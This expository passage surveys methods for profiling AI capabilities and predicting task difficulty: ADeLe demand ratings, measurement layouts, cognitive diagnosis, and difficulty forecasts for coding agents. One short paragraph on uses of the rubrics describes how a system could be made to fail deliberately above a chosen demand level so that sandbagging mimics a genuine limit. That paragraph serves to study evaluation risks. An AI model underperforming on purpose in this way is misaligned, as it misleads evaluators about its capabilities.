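Evaluators can use the demand profiles to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues say the tasks should cover a wide range of the intended demand, with an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. The tasks should also average below 2 on every other demand. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions, and only five had a wide enough range on any intended demand.

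| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Demands with a wide enough range | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science | 73.5% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention | 88.0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Atypicality | 98.3% |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Applied and natural science | 83.7% |
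| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |

The conditions are fairly strict conventions. A benchmark of only level-4 logic problems would fail because its range is too narrow, yet it could be a good test of whether a system can handle level-4 logic. A written exam whose questions averaged level 2 for comprehension would also fail. The researchers also had to translate the designers' aims into their 18 categories. The individual profiles are more informative than the overall verdict because they show which other demands might be causing the failures.

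Demand ratings help explain why people disagree about whether AI systems can reason. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People have used all four as tests of reasoning. GSM8K's problems are typically rated level 2 or lower for reasoning, while those in the hard half of OlymMATH are mostly rated level 4. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

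The profiles predict the order correctly but not the size of the last drop. The system's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logic, so it should have had a better than even chance of solving a level-4 problem, but it solved only 13% of the hard half. Either one of its other abilities was much too low, or problems with many high demands are harder than any single curve predicts.

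Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning systems collapse on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there are enough pieces. Adding pieces mostly raises the puzzles' volume rating and leaves their reasoning rating at around levels 2 to 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the collapse reflects the amount of work and not a lack of reasoning. This conclusion depends partly on how they define reasoning, because their rubrics treat a long chain of simple steps as more work at the same reasoning level. Someone who considers keeping track of a long plan to be part of reasoning could accept the same ratings and disagree with the conclusion.

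### Predicting success on new tasks

For each system, the researchers train a predictor on the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability rating. The predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They measure its accuracy as the probability that a task the system passed gets a higher forecast than a task it failed. Guessing would score 0.5, as would forecasting the benchmark's average score for every task.

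The study tested its predictor on unseen tasks of familiar kinds, on kinds of task left out of the training data, and on benchmarks left out entirely. The table compares this predictor with simpler ones from the same study.

| Ratings used | Familiar kinds | New kinds | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
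| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

As the main baseline, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict success from a task's text. It did about as well as the demand-based predictor on familiar kinds of task but fell to 0.79 on new kinds, while a predictor based on average word meanings fell to 0.74. On new benchmarks, both lost much more accuracy than the demand-based predictor. Training the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip for each system's random forest, not counting the work of rating the tasks.

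The demand-based forecasts were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual pass rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar kinds of task and about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

The bottom row of the table, for which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, matters most for judging whether 18 rubrics are needed. The detailed ratings did much better than this single rating on familiar kinds of task, but their advantage shrank to about 0.05 on new benchmarks. Six ratings did nearly as well as 19 on the new benchmarks, though the researchers chose those six using results from all the benchmarks, which slightly inflates their performance. The detailed ratings help, but much of what carries over to an unfamiliar benchmark seems to be a general sense of how hard each task is.

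Forecasts were weaker for o1, the strongest system. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the forecasts for o1 scored 0.67 on new benchmarks, about the same as with GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard tasks and to the many combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks don't cover.

The researchers also tried to predict success directly from the ability profile, without training. They converted each gap between ability and demand into a probability and averaged these, with a further term for unguessability. The best version scored 0.76 on the full set. With averaging, strengths can easily offset a weakness that should cause failure. In the earlier example, the researchers predicted failure for a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Multiplying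 them, as in Embretson's rule, gives 0.07, while their geometric mean, one of the averages the researchers tested, is 0.52.

### Human categories and correlated ratings

The list of demands comes largely from human psychology. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from an earlier set of 14 abilities, which also drew on research on animals and AI. AI systems may have quite different strengths and weaknesses from people. For example, counting the letters in a word is easy for nearly everyone but might be hard for a language model, for reasons that no rubric covers.

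They reply that they chose categories that people can understand, and did not assume that abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people. They included a demand whenever they could imagine tasks that needed a lot of it and little of another, so that the list would not depend on the systems of a particular year. For example, reasoning demands might have seemed unimportant in a study of 2023 systems, because those systems differed less in reasoning. They expect to add demands later.

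The accuracy of the predictions supports the choice of the 18 demands better than the reasons given for it. Predictions from ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, scored only 0.66 on familiar kinds of task, as did predictions based on a list of six common uses of language models. The 18 demands are therefore more useful than those two lists, though a list derived from the ways AI systems fail might be better still.

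Another objection is that the ratings are correlated. Abstraction correlates above 0.8 with both logical reasoning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), so a task rated high on one is usually rated high on the others. Zhou and colleagues point out that most of the correlations are low or moderate, and that they partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Two correlated demands are still distinct if some tasks rate high on one but not the other.

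This answers the objection that the rubrics are redundant, but the demands may still be confounded in the available tasks. Confounding does little harm to forecasts for similar tasks. However, to claim that a system failed because it lacked logical ability, evaluators need evidence that the demand for abstraction didn't cause the failure.

Some of the correlation might come from the rater, since GPT-4o may raise its ratings on several rubrics at once when a question looks hard. Evaluators could test this with generated tasks. In *CogniLoad*, for instance, the number of statements varies independently of the other settings, so they could check whether adding statements raises the volume ratings without changing the knowledge ratings.

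### Uses and extensions

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the ratings to send each question to the system most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person when every system is likely to fail. Both uses need only a forecast, so correlated demands are less of a problem here than in explaining performance. To profile systems with fewer tasks, they removed most of the tasks whose ratings closely matched those of many others. The remaining 6,179 tasks gave similar ability profiles.

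They invite others to add rubrics through a public platform, including ones for images, robotics and agents that use tools. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's authors is particularly interested in extending the method from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. This would require changing the success curves, because more logical ability is always better for solving tasks, but the safest level of a trait such as caution may lie in the middle.

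Publishing the rubrics also creates a risk that a developer could use them to make a system look less capable, by having it fail every task above a chosen level of some demand. These failures would produce a curve like that of a system with a real limit, so they would be harder to recognise as deliberate than failures scattered at random.

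## Joint models of several abilities and demands

Because ADeLe fits a separate curve for each demand, a system's failure on a question that needs both logic and chemistry can lower the estimates of both abilities, even if the system lacked only one. A joint model estimates all the abilities together, using the system's results on other tasks to infer which one it probably lacked.

Suppose an agent in a simulated 3D world watches a reward roll behind a wall and has to fetch it. It must understand that the reward still exists, an ability psychologists call object permanence, and find its way there. Suppose also that, before the test, there is an even chance that the agent lacks object permanence, in which case it always fails. If the agent reaches visible rewards 95% of the time, a single failure raises the probability that it lacks object permanence to 95%. If it reaches them only half the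 time, the same failure raises that probability only to 67%. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023).

### Compensatory and noncompensatory rules

A multidimensional response model gives each system several abilities. In the most common version, which is compensatory, the abilities add up:

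$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik} - b_j\right)}}$$

Here *a*ⱼₖ is the weight of ability *k* on task *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the task's overall difficulty. The noncompensatory alternative is Embretson's product rule. It calculates a chance of success for each demand from the system's ability minus the level the task requires, then multiplies these chances together.

For example, a task might have a demand of 2 for both memory and navigation, and a system might have a memory ability of 4 and a navigation ability of 1. The system's margins (ability minus demand) are then +2 for memory and −1 for navigation. With equal weights and a difficulty of 4, the additive rule gives a total of 1 and a 73% chance of success. The product rule gives 0.88 × 0.27, or 24%.

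There are also rules in between. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a "soft minimum" of the margins *m*, which they then convert into a probability with the usual logistic curve:

$$z_j = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_{jk}}\right)$$

*K* is the number of demands the task makes, and α is a constant. When τ is near 0, *z* is the average margin plus α, so strengths offset weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin matters. With α at 0, the rules give these forecasts for the example:

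| Rule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Sum of the margins | 73% |
| Average of the margins (τ near 0) | 62% |
| Soft minimum (τ = 1) | 41% |
| Smallest margin only | 27% |
| Product of the two chances | 24% |

The choice of rule matters even more when the analyst estimates abilities from results. Suppose the product rule is correct, the system passes 24% of many such tasks, and the analyst knows that its memory ability is 4. With the additive rule, the analyst would estimate the system's navigation ability as −1.2 instead of 1.

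The additive rule also makes abilities harder to separate. If every task needs both memory and navigation with equal weights, only the total affects the results. A system with abilities of 4 and 1 would then have the same chance of success on every task as one with 1 and 4, whatever the demand levels. To distinguish them, the analyst would need tasks that require only one ability or weight the two differently. Under the product rule, a task with a high memory demand and a low navigation demand is enough to distinguish the two systems.

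Prunty and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with 20 artificial systems whose abilities they knew. Nearly every task in their set demanded language, general knowledge and the integration of information. When they averaged the margins, the correlations between true and estimated abilities on these three demands were only 0.61 to 0.73. With a τ of 1, they rose to 0.83 to 0.92, although the correlation for one other ability fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The researchers chose a τ of 1 partly because of these gains. But they simulated the results with the same rule they used to fit them, so the simulations show how well the method works if the rule is right, not whether real systems follow it.

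Noncompensatory models can be hard to fit because they require a separate difficulty estimate for each demand of each task. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports that one such model never converged when fitted to a physics test. Recording the demand levels in advance avoids this problem because the analyst then estimates only the abilities.

### Building and fitting a measurement layout

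Burden and colleagues developed a general form for such models, called measurement layouts. A layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The inputs are the recorded features of each task and the system's unknown abilities, biases and noise level. Formulas at the arrows, called linking functions, turn these inputs into the chance of success.

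Their first example used the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents had to reach rewards in a 3D arena. To build the layout, they listed the features that might make a reward hard to reach: its distance, its size, whether it started behind the agent, and whether it was to the left or right. They then gave the agent an ability to match each main demand, on the same scale as the demand. Navigation ability *N* has the units of distance, and visual ability *V* has those of size, reversed so that smaller rewards count as more demanding. The next step was to write a formula for each part of the task:

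$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\big(N - \text{distance}\times(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{behind}) + \text{bias}\times\text{side}\big)$$

$$P_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - \text{smallness})$$

Here σ is the logistic curve, "behind" is 1 for a reward behind the agent and 0 for one in front, and "side" is −1 for left and 1 for right. The researchers multiplied the two chances, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Finally, they mixed in some noise:

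$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\text{noise})\,P_{\text{nav}}P_{\text{vis}} + \text{noise}\times\nu$$

where ν is one minus the agent's average success rate. An agent with a navigation ability of 4, a visual ability of 1.5 and no bias or noise has a 64% chance of reaching a reward straight ahead at distance 2 with a smallness of 0.5. If the reward starts behind the agent, the distance counts as 3 and the chance falls to 53%.

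To fit the model, the researchers started with flat priors for the two abilities and used Markov chain Monte Carlo to find which combinations of values were plausible given an agent's results on 69 tasks. They fitted each of the 68 agents separately, so adding an agent doesn't change the other agents' profiles. The agent Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks and had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 and an estimated visual ability of 0.92. A navigation ability of 2.5 means an even chance of managing the navigation part of a task when the reward is 2.5 units straight ahead. Another agent, daydayup, passed 52% and had estimates of 3.5 for navigation and 0.74 for visual ability.

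The difference in navigation ability could easily be zero, because the standard deviations of the two estimates were 1.1 and 1.3. The results therefore don't establish that daydayup navigates better and sees worse. Sixty-nine tasks are enough to separate good agents from bad ones, but too few to reliably distinguish the profiles of two agents with similar scores.

For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted success on held-out tasks better than the agent's overall pass rate did. It did not improve predictions for the strongest agents. In the published formula, even an agent with the highest possible visual ability, 1.9, has at most an 87% chance of reaching the largest reward, yet several agents passed 99% of the tasks. The fixed slope of the logistic curve causes this limit. A steeper slope would remove it, but the researcher would then have one more value to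 choose.

### Recovering planted abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the contest agents, so Burden and colleagues ran a second test with artificial agents. They split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks about object permanence, navigation and related abilities. Some agents had a single weakness, such as failing whenever there was a ramp. Others succeeded only on some kinds of task, and two "fraudsters" lacked object permanence but did well by going to wherever they had last seen the reward. Team B knew the tasks but not the agents, and had to infer each agent's ability profile from its results, using a model with seven abilities.

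Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly and was best at finding single weaknesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 over all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A built using only features in Team B's layout. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly. The ability estimates were therefore fairly accurate when the layout included the right features, but not very informative on average when it didn't.

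Team B judged both fraudsters to have object permanence. The fraudsters' strategy failed on only a small group of tasks, so their results looked like those of a strong agent with a few unlucky failures.

The most instructive failure is Team B's diagnosis of Agent 23. Team A had designed this agent to solve hidden-reward tasks only when the reward was under one of three cups. The layout had no feature for the kind of task, and the cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so Team B wrongly concluded that the agent had poor object permanence and trouble with platforms. The layout's forecasts for this agent were still nearly perfect. Their average squared error on new tasks was 0.012, compared with 0.250 for forecasts from the agent's overall pass rate.

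The layout predicted better than the overall pass rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Those five included both fraudsters and the agent that passed everything.

### Groups of cooperating agents

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, which tests how groups of agents behave in simulated social situations. Teams submitted agents, and the organisers placed them in 51 unfamiliar scenarios alongside pre-programmed agents. The score was the average reward per submitted agent.

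The organisers had recorded whether each scenario made each of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Several demands always occurred in the same scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues kept one from each such group. They also dropped every demand that went with higher scores, on the grounds that a demand should make a task harder. Seven remained. Their layout predicts a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying seven factors:

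$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Each θ is an ability between 0 and 1. The researchers interpret ρ, the "base chance", as the chance of success when a scenario makes no social demands.

Submissions with higher scores did not consistently have higher social abilities, and some with lower scores did better on reciprocity and following conventions. The high scorers did have a higher base chance, and the winning team had hand-coded its agents for the particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading submissions may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

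This explanation is plausible, but the abilities are harder to interpret than they look. The formula multiplies by the base chance ρ once for every absent demand, so if ρ is 0.82, a scenario with none of the seven demands has an expected score of 0.82⁷, or about 0.25. An ability also indicates a weakness only if it is below ρ. One submission had a ρ of 0.82 and an ability of 0.98 for joining a group as a visitor, so the formula predicts a higher score when a scenario includes that demand.

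The layouts predicted scores better than the submission's average did in most cases, and about as well as linear regression. Two machine-learning methods that allow for interactions were slightly more accurate. However, the researchers divided each submission's runs into blocks of five and held out a fifth of the blocks rather than a fifth of the scenarios, so the test mostly measures how well the methods predict repeat runs in familiar scenarios.

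Results for language-model agents were similar or worse. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) found that measurement layouts performed as well as linear regression but worse than a method based on decision trees. For some agents, every method did worse than the baseline.

### Cognitive diagnosis

A measurement layout needs a level for each demand. Cognitive diagnosis, a related approach from educational testing, needs only a table of which skills each task requires. This skill table is a Q-matrix like Fischer's, with a 1 for each skill that the task needs and a 0 for each that it doesn't. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces its use in diagnosis to work by the psychologist Kikumi Tatsuoka in 1983. The classic models treat each skill as something a test taker either has or lacks. In the best-known noncompensatory one, DINA,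 the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \begin{cases}1 - s_j & \text{with every skill the task needs}\\ g_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. Its counterpart DINO requires only one of the listed skills.

Suppose Task 1 needs algebra, Task 2 needs geometry and Task 3 needs both, with a slip chance of 0.1 and a guess chance of 0.2. A system passes Task 1 and fails the other two. If all four combinations of skills were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system has algebra but not geometry is now 79%. If all three tasks had needed both skills, the results could not have shown which skill was missing.

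*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate 35 mathematical abilities of 41 language models. The abilities include areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and processes, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model first listed the abilities that each benchmark question needed and organised them into a hierarchy, and experts reviewed the whole hierarchy. A language model then filled in the skill table, and the experts checked a 10% sample of it.

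Each ability here is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a skill that a system has or lacks. For each skill in a question's row, the model subtracts the question's difficulty from the system's ability and multiplies the result by the question's discrimination. A neural network combines these numbers into a predicted chance of success. Its weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance. The network learns how the skills combine, so researchers don't have to choose an additive or a product rule.

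Zhang and colleagues compared ability estimates from three mathematics benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had more than 10 questions in all three, and for 14 of these the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. These correlations are encouraging, but a single general ability at mathematics would also produce them. The evidence for separate abilities would be better if a system's geometry estimate on one benchmark predicted its geometry estimate on another better than its algebra estimate did.

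To test predictions, they held out 10% of the questions in each benchmark and gave every held-out question the same difficulty. Their predictions averaged above 0.81 on the measure used for ADeLe's forecasts, where guessing scores 0.5. The average was between 0.77 and 0.81 when they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted results on another.

The baseline, an ordinary one-ability response model, scored 0.5. It had to, because it treated all new questions as equally difficult and so gave a system the same chance on each. The comparison shows that the skill table contains information about which questions are hard, but not that 35 abilities predict better than one ability combined with a decent estimate of each question's difficulty. A single difficulty rating was already fairly useful on ADeLe's tasks.

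### Errors in the structure

In all these methods, the researcher decides which abilities exist and which tasks need them. If a problem needs both algebra and geometry but the skill table lists only algebra, failures caused by weak geometry will lower the estimate for algebra.

Leaving the structure open creates a different problem, because different sets of abilities can fit the data equally well. In an additive model with two unlabelled abilities, for example, an analyst could replace them with their sum and their difference, adjust each task's weights, and get exactly the same predictions. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such estimates are in *SkillEval*, using data from 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions. When they refitted a model with unlabelled abilities from a different random start, the correlation between the old and new estimates of each ability averaged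 about 0. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the average only to between 0.10 and 0.43. With a fixed table of 100 skills, the correlation was 0.96.

Forecasts on unseen questions were worse with the table, scoring 0.72 compared with about 0.75 without it, because the table limits each question to its listed skills. Stable estimates can also be consistently wrong. Three annotators checked 780 of the links between skills and questions and rejected 16% of them by majority vote. They judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, so the check couldn't reveal skills missing from the table.

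In the soft-minimum rule, raising all of a system's abilities by 1 and lowering its constant α by 1 leaves its chance of success on every task unchanged. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate α for each artificial system, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12. Using one α for all the systems raised it to 0.98. The estimates of each system's relative strengths and weaknesses were equally accurate either way, with a correlation of 0.92.

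The researchers then profiled six language models from Google and OpenAI. They merged sixteen of the demands they had rated into eight because those demands overlapped so much across tasks. All six models were relatively strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaker in planning and in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in planning, at 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best model. These scores depend on the soft-minimum rule, which the researchers have not yet tested on real tasks.

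### Comparing rival structures

Researchers usually compare two structures by fitting both to the same results and checking which better predicts held-out results. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) treats the additive and product rules as rival hypotheses about how language models plan. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) sets out to compare skill tables in the same way, by how well each predicts real students' answers.

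Such comparisons need tasks for which the structures give different predictions. If a system's two margins are always equal and lie between −1 and 2, an additive formula with suitable constants stays within 2 percentage points of the product rule, and it would take thousands of results to tell them apart. Tasks that combine a large surplus with a shortfall, like the memory and navigation example, can distinguish them with far fewer results.

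Adding platforms to the cup tasks, or removing them from the other hidden-reward tasks, would have exposed Team B's mistake about Agent 23. If the agent really had trouble with platforms, the first change would make it fail and the second would help it. Under Team A's actual design, neither change would affect its performance. Held-out tasks from the same collection would not have exposed the mistake, because the cup tasks in that collection never had platforms.

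## Predicting the difficulty of tasks no system has attempted

Building a measurement layout requires deciding in advance which demands matter, but a benchmark designer who only wants to predict how hard draft tasks will be can use a regression to find which properties correlate with difficulty. Trial runs would give better estimates, but they are expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

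An evaluation designer first uses an ordinary response model to estimate the difficulty of tasks that AI systems have already attempted. A program turns each task's text into a list of numbers, and a regression finds the weights that best predict difficulty from those numbers. For a new task, the designer computes the same numbers, applies the weights to predict its difficulty, and compares that prediction with the estimated ability of a system that has results on other tasks.

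Suppose a language model scores each programming task from 1 to 5 for the complexity of the change and for how hard the fault is to find, and the regression gives

$$\text{difficulty} = -3 + 0.8 \times \text{complexity} + 0.5 \times \text{debugging}$$

A task with scores of 4 and 2 has a predicted difficulty of 1.2. An agent with an ability of 2 is 0.8 above that, so its forecast chance of success is 69%. This is Fischer's approach with a language model instead of the experts.

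### Embeddings and rubric scores

An embedding is a language model's numerical summary of a text. It consists of values, usually thousands of them, recorded from inside the model's network after it reads the text. Nobody has to decide which features to look for, and the same procedure works for medical questions and software repairs. However, a person can't tell what any single value means, so a designer who learns that a task has a high predicted difficulty doesn't learn why.

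A language model produces rubric scores by answering a fixed set of questions about the task, as GPT-4o did for ADeLe. Each score measures a named property, so the designer can see from the weights which properties are associated with difficulty, though not whether they cause it. But somebody has to write the rubric, and they may leave out something important.

With thousands of embedding values and only a few hundred tasks, an ordinary regression could reproduce every known difficulty and still predict new ones badly. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimise

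$$\sum_j \Big(b_j - w_0 - \sum_k w_k x_{jk}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. The analyst sets λ by trying several values and checking which predicts best on tasks left out of the fit.

In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022) used off-the-shelf regression methods to predict difficulty in areas of AI ranging from classification to automated reasoning. They wanted to tell whether a system had failed because the task was hard or for some other reason.

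Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, applied the idea to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, with answers from 172 language models. They put a short description of the dataset in front of each question, so that one regression could cover all the datasets, and represented the text by 4,096 embedding values. They trained the feature weights and the abilities jointly. The resulting model fitted the answers about as well as a Rasch model with a separate difficulty for each question. Their formula has no residual term, so it is a linear logistic test model with 4,096 features.

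They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The difficulty that the regression predicted for these questions differed from the requested difficulty by only 0.12 to 0.15 units on average, but this comparison doesn't use difficulty measured from real answers. A better check used eight language models that they had left out of the calibration. Their abilities on generated safety questions correlated at about 0.81 with their abilities on the original ones.

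### Forecasts for coding agents

In a 2026 roadmap for measurement in AI, Truong and colleagues judged that difficulty prediction worked for reading comprehension and factual multiple-choice questions but had not been tested on interactive tasks. The same month, Ge and Kryvosheieva's group tested it on such tasks, using public results from four benchmarks for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents repair real software, while in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they work on the command line. In GSO, they have to make a program run at 95% or more of the speed an expert achieved.

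For the rubric scores, Claude Opus 4.6 read the problem statement, the tests that check the answer and a reference solution. It then scored 12 properties, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how precisely the statement describes the fault. GPT-5.4 explored the software repository and scored three more, including the repository's size. For the embeddings, a third language model read the statement, the solution and then a question about how difficult the task would be for a coding agent.

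Ge and colleagues measure forecast accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing scores 0.5. In Ge and colleagues' study, the success and the failure can come from different agents as well as different tasks.

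| Features | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Rubric scores | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Response model fitted with all responses | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The baseline predicts an agent's average success rate for every task. The bottom row comes from an ordinary response model that was fitted to data that included the held-out results, so it represents a ceiling for forecast accuracy rather than a forecast.

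Fifteen readable scores did better than thousands of embedding values on three of the four benchmarks, and using both added at most about 0.01. Both kinds of features benefited somewhat from how they were selected. The researchers picked the 15 scores by hand from 28 for their usefulness on these benchmarks, and chose the language model that produced the embeddings from 17 candidates by its performance on SWE-bench Verified.

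Rubric scores also depend on which model assigns them. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the rater for the 12 properties. Accuracy on GSO with both kinds of features fell from 0.804 to 0.701, which is no better than the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it rose from 0.810 to 0.828.

Adding more of the task's materials to the rubric improved the forecasts, but by very different amounts:

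| Benchmark | Statement only | Also the repository | Also the tests | Also the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

On GSO, predictions from the problem statement alone were no better than the baseline, and most of the improvement came from the solution. An intricate solution is good evidence that a task is hard, but it exists only if somebody has solved the task. The method therefore has the least information about problems that no person has solved.

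Ge and Kryvosheieva's group used two-stage fitting and report that it beat joint training on most benchmarks, but their figures suggest the two methods did about equally well. With both kinds of features, joint training scored 0.843 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.750 on SWE-bench Pro, 0.781 on GSO and 0.807 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores are slightly better than the two-stage results in the first table on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

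A harder test was to fit the regression on three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth. With rubric scores, the AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, against baselines of 0.571 and 0.637. These forecasts were less accurate than those for new tasks from a familiar benchmark, and the gain over the baseline was no smaller only because the baseline had also got worse. Adding the embeddings lowered the AUC on both benchmarks, perhaps because a regression on thousands of values fits peculiarities of the benchmarks it was trained on.

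The AUC is also unaffected by a constant error in predicted difficulty, which matters a lot for a new benchmark. If the regression underestimated the difficulty of every GSO task by 3 units, all the forecast chances of success would be much too high, but their order and the AUC would not change. A designer can therefore learn which draft tasks are likely to be hardest without learning how many of them agents will pass.

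### Why a high AUC can hide poor difficulty estimates

The baseline uses no information about the tasks, yet it scores 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified. It orders many pairs correctly only because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones.

The next table shows how the AUC depends on *R*², the share of the variation in difficulty that the features explain. It assumes that abilities and difficulties follow bell curves with the same average and standard deviations of 2 and 3, respectively. These values roughly reproduce the baseline and ceiling on SWE-bench Verified.

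| *R*² for difficulty | AUC across all agents | AUC for one average agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

An AUC of 0.84 would thus mean that the features explain about half of the variation in difficulty, leaving a residual with a standard deviation of 2.1. If a task's predicted difficulty equals an agent's ability, the forecast is 50%, but the true chance of success could easily be 11% or 89%. A wider range of ability among agents would inflate the AUC further. If ability had a standard deviation of 4, forecasts that ignored the tasks would score 0.86.

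Overconfident forecasts don't lower the AUC. Ge and Kryvosheieva's group put the predicted difficulty straight into the Rasch formula, without a residual for the error in that prediction. For an agent 2 units above the predicted difficulty, the formula gives an 88% chance of success. Averaging over a residual with a standard deviation of 2.1 would give about 78%. This correction moves every forecast towards one half but keeps them in the same order, so the AUC stays the same.

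Reporting how well the features predict difficulty itself is more informative. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) does this for three benchmarks, using difficulties estimated from the answers of thousands of language models. One benchmark is GSM8K, another consists mostly of logic puzzles, and the third, WinoGrande, tests whether a system can use common sense to fill a blank in a sentence.

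They also developed a way to find readable features automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks at sets of easy and hard questions and suggests what makes the hard ones harder. Another language model decides whether each suggestion applies to each question, and a regression predicts difficulty from these yes-or-no answers. The table gives *R*² on held-out questions, where a negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average difficulty every time.

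| Method | GSM8K | Logic puzzles | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on the difficulties | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Regression on an embedding | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct estimate, after 10 examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Regression on the suggested explanations | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The readable explanations beat the embedding on all three benchmarks, but even they left 63% of the variation unexplained on GSM8K and almost all of it on WinoGrande. Logic puzzles were harder if the solver had to put at least five things in order. Another explanation, that the reference answer was wrong, applied to only 1% of GSM8K questions, but those were 3.7 units harder than the rest.

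### What exam research has found

Exam researchers have worked since the 1990s on predicting how hard a question will be before anyone answers it, because trying out new questions on people takes months and risks leaking them. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 articles containing 46 studies. All the studies predicted difficulties measured from people's answers, so they are evidence about the method and not about which tasks are hard for AI systems.

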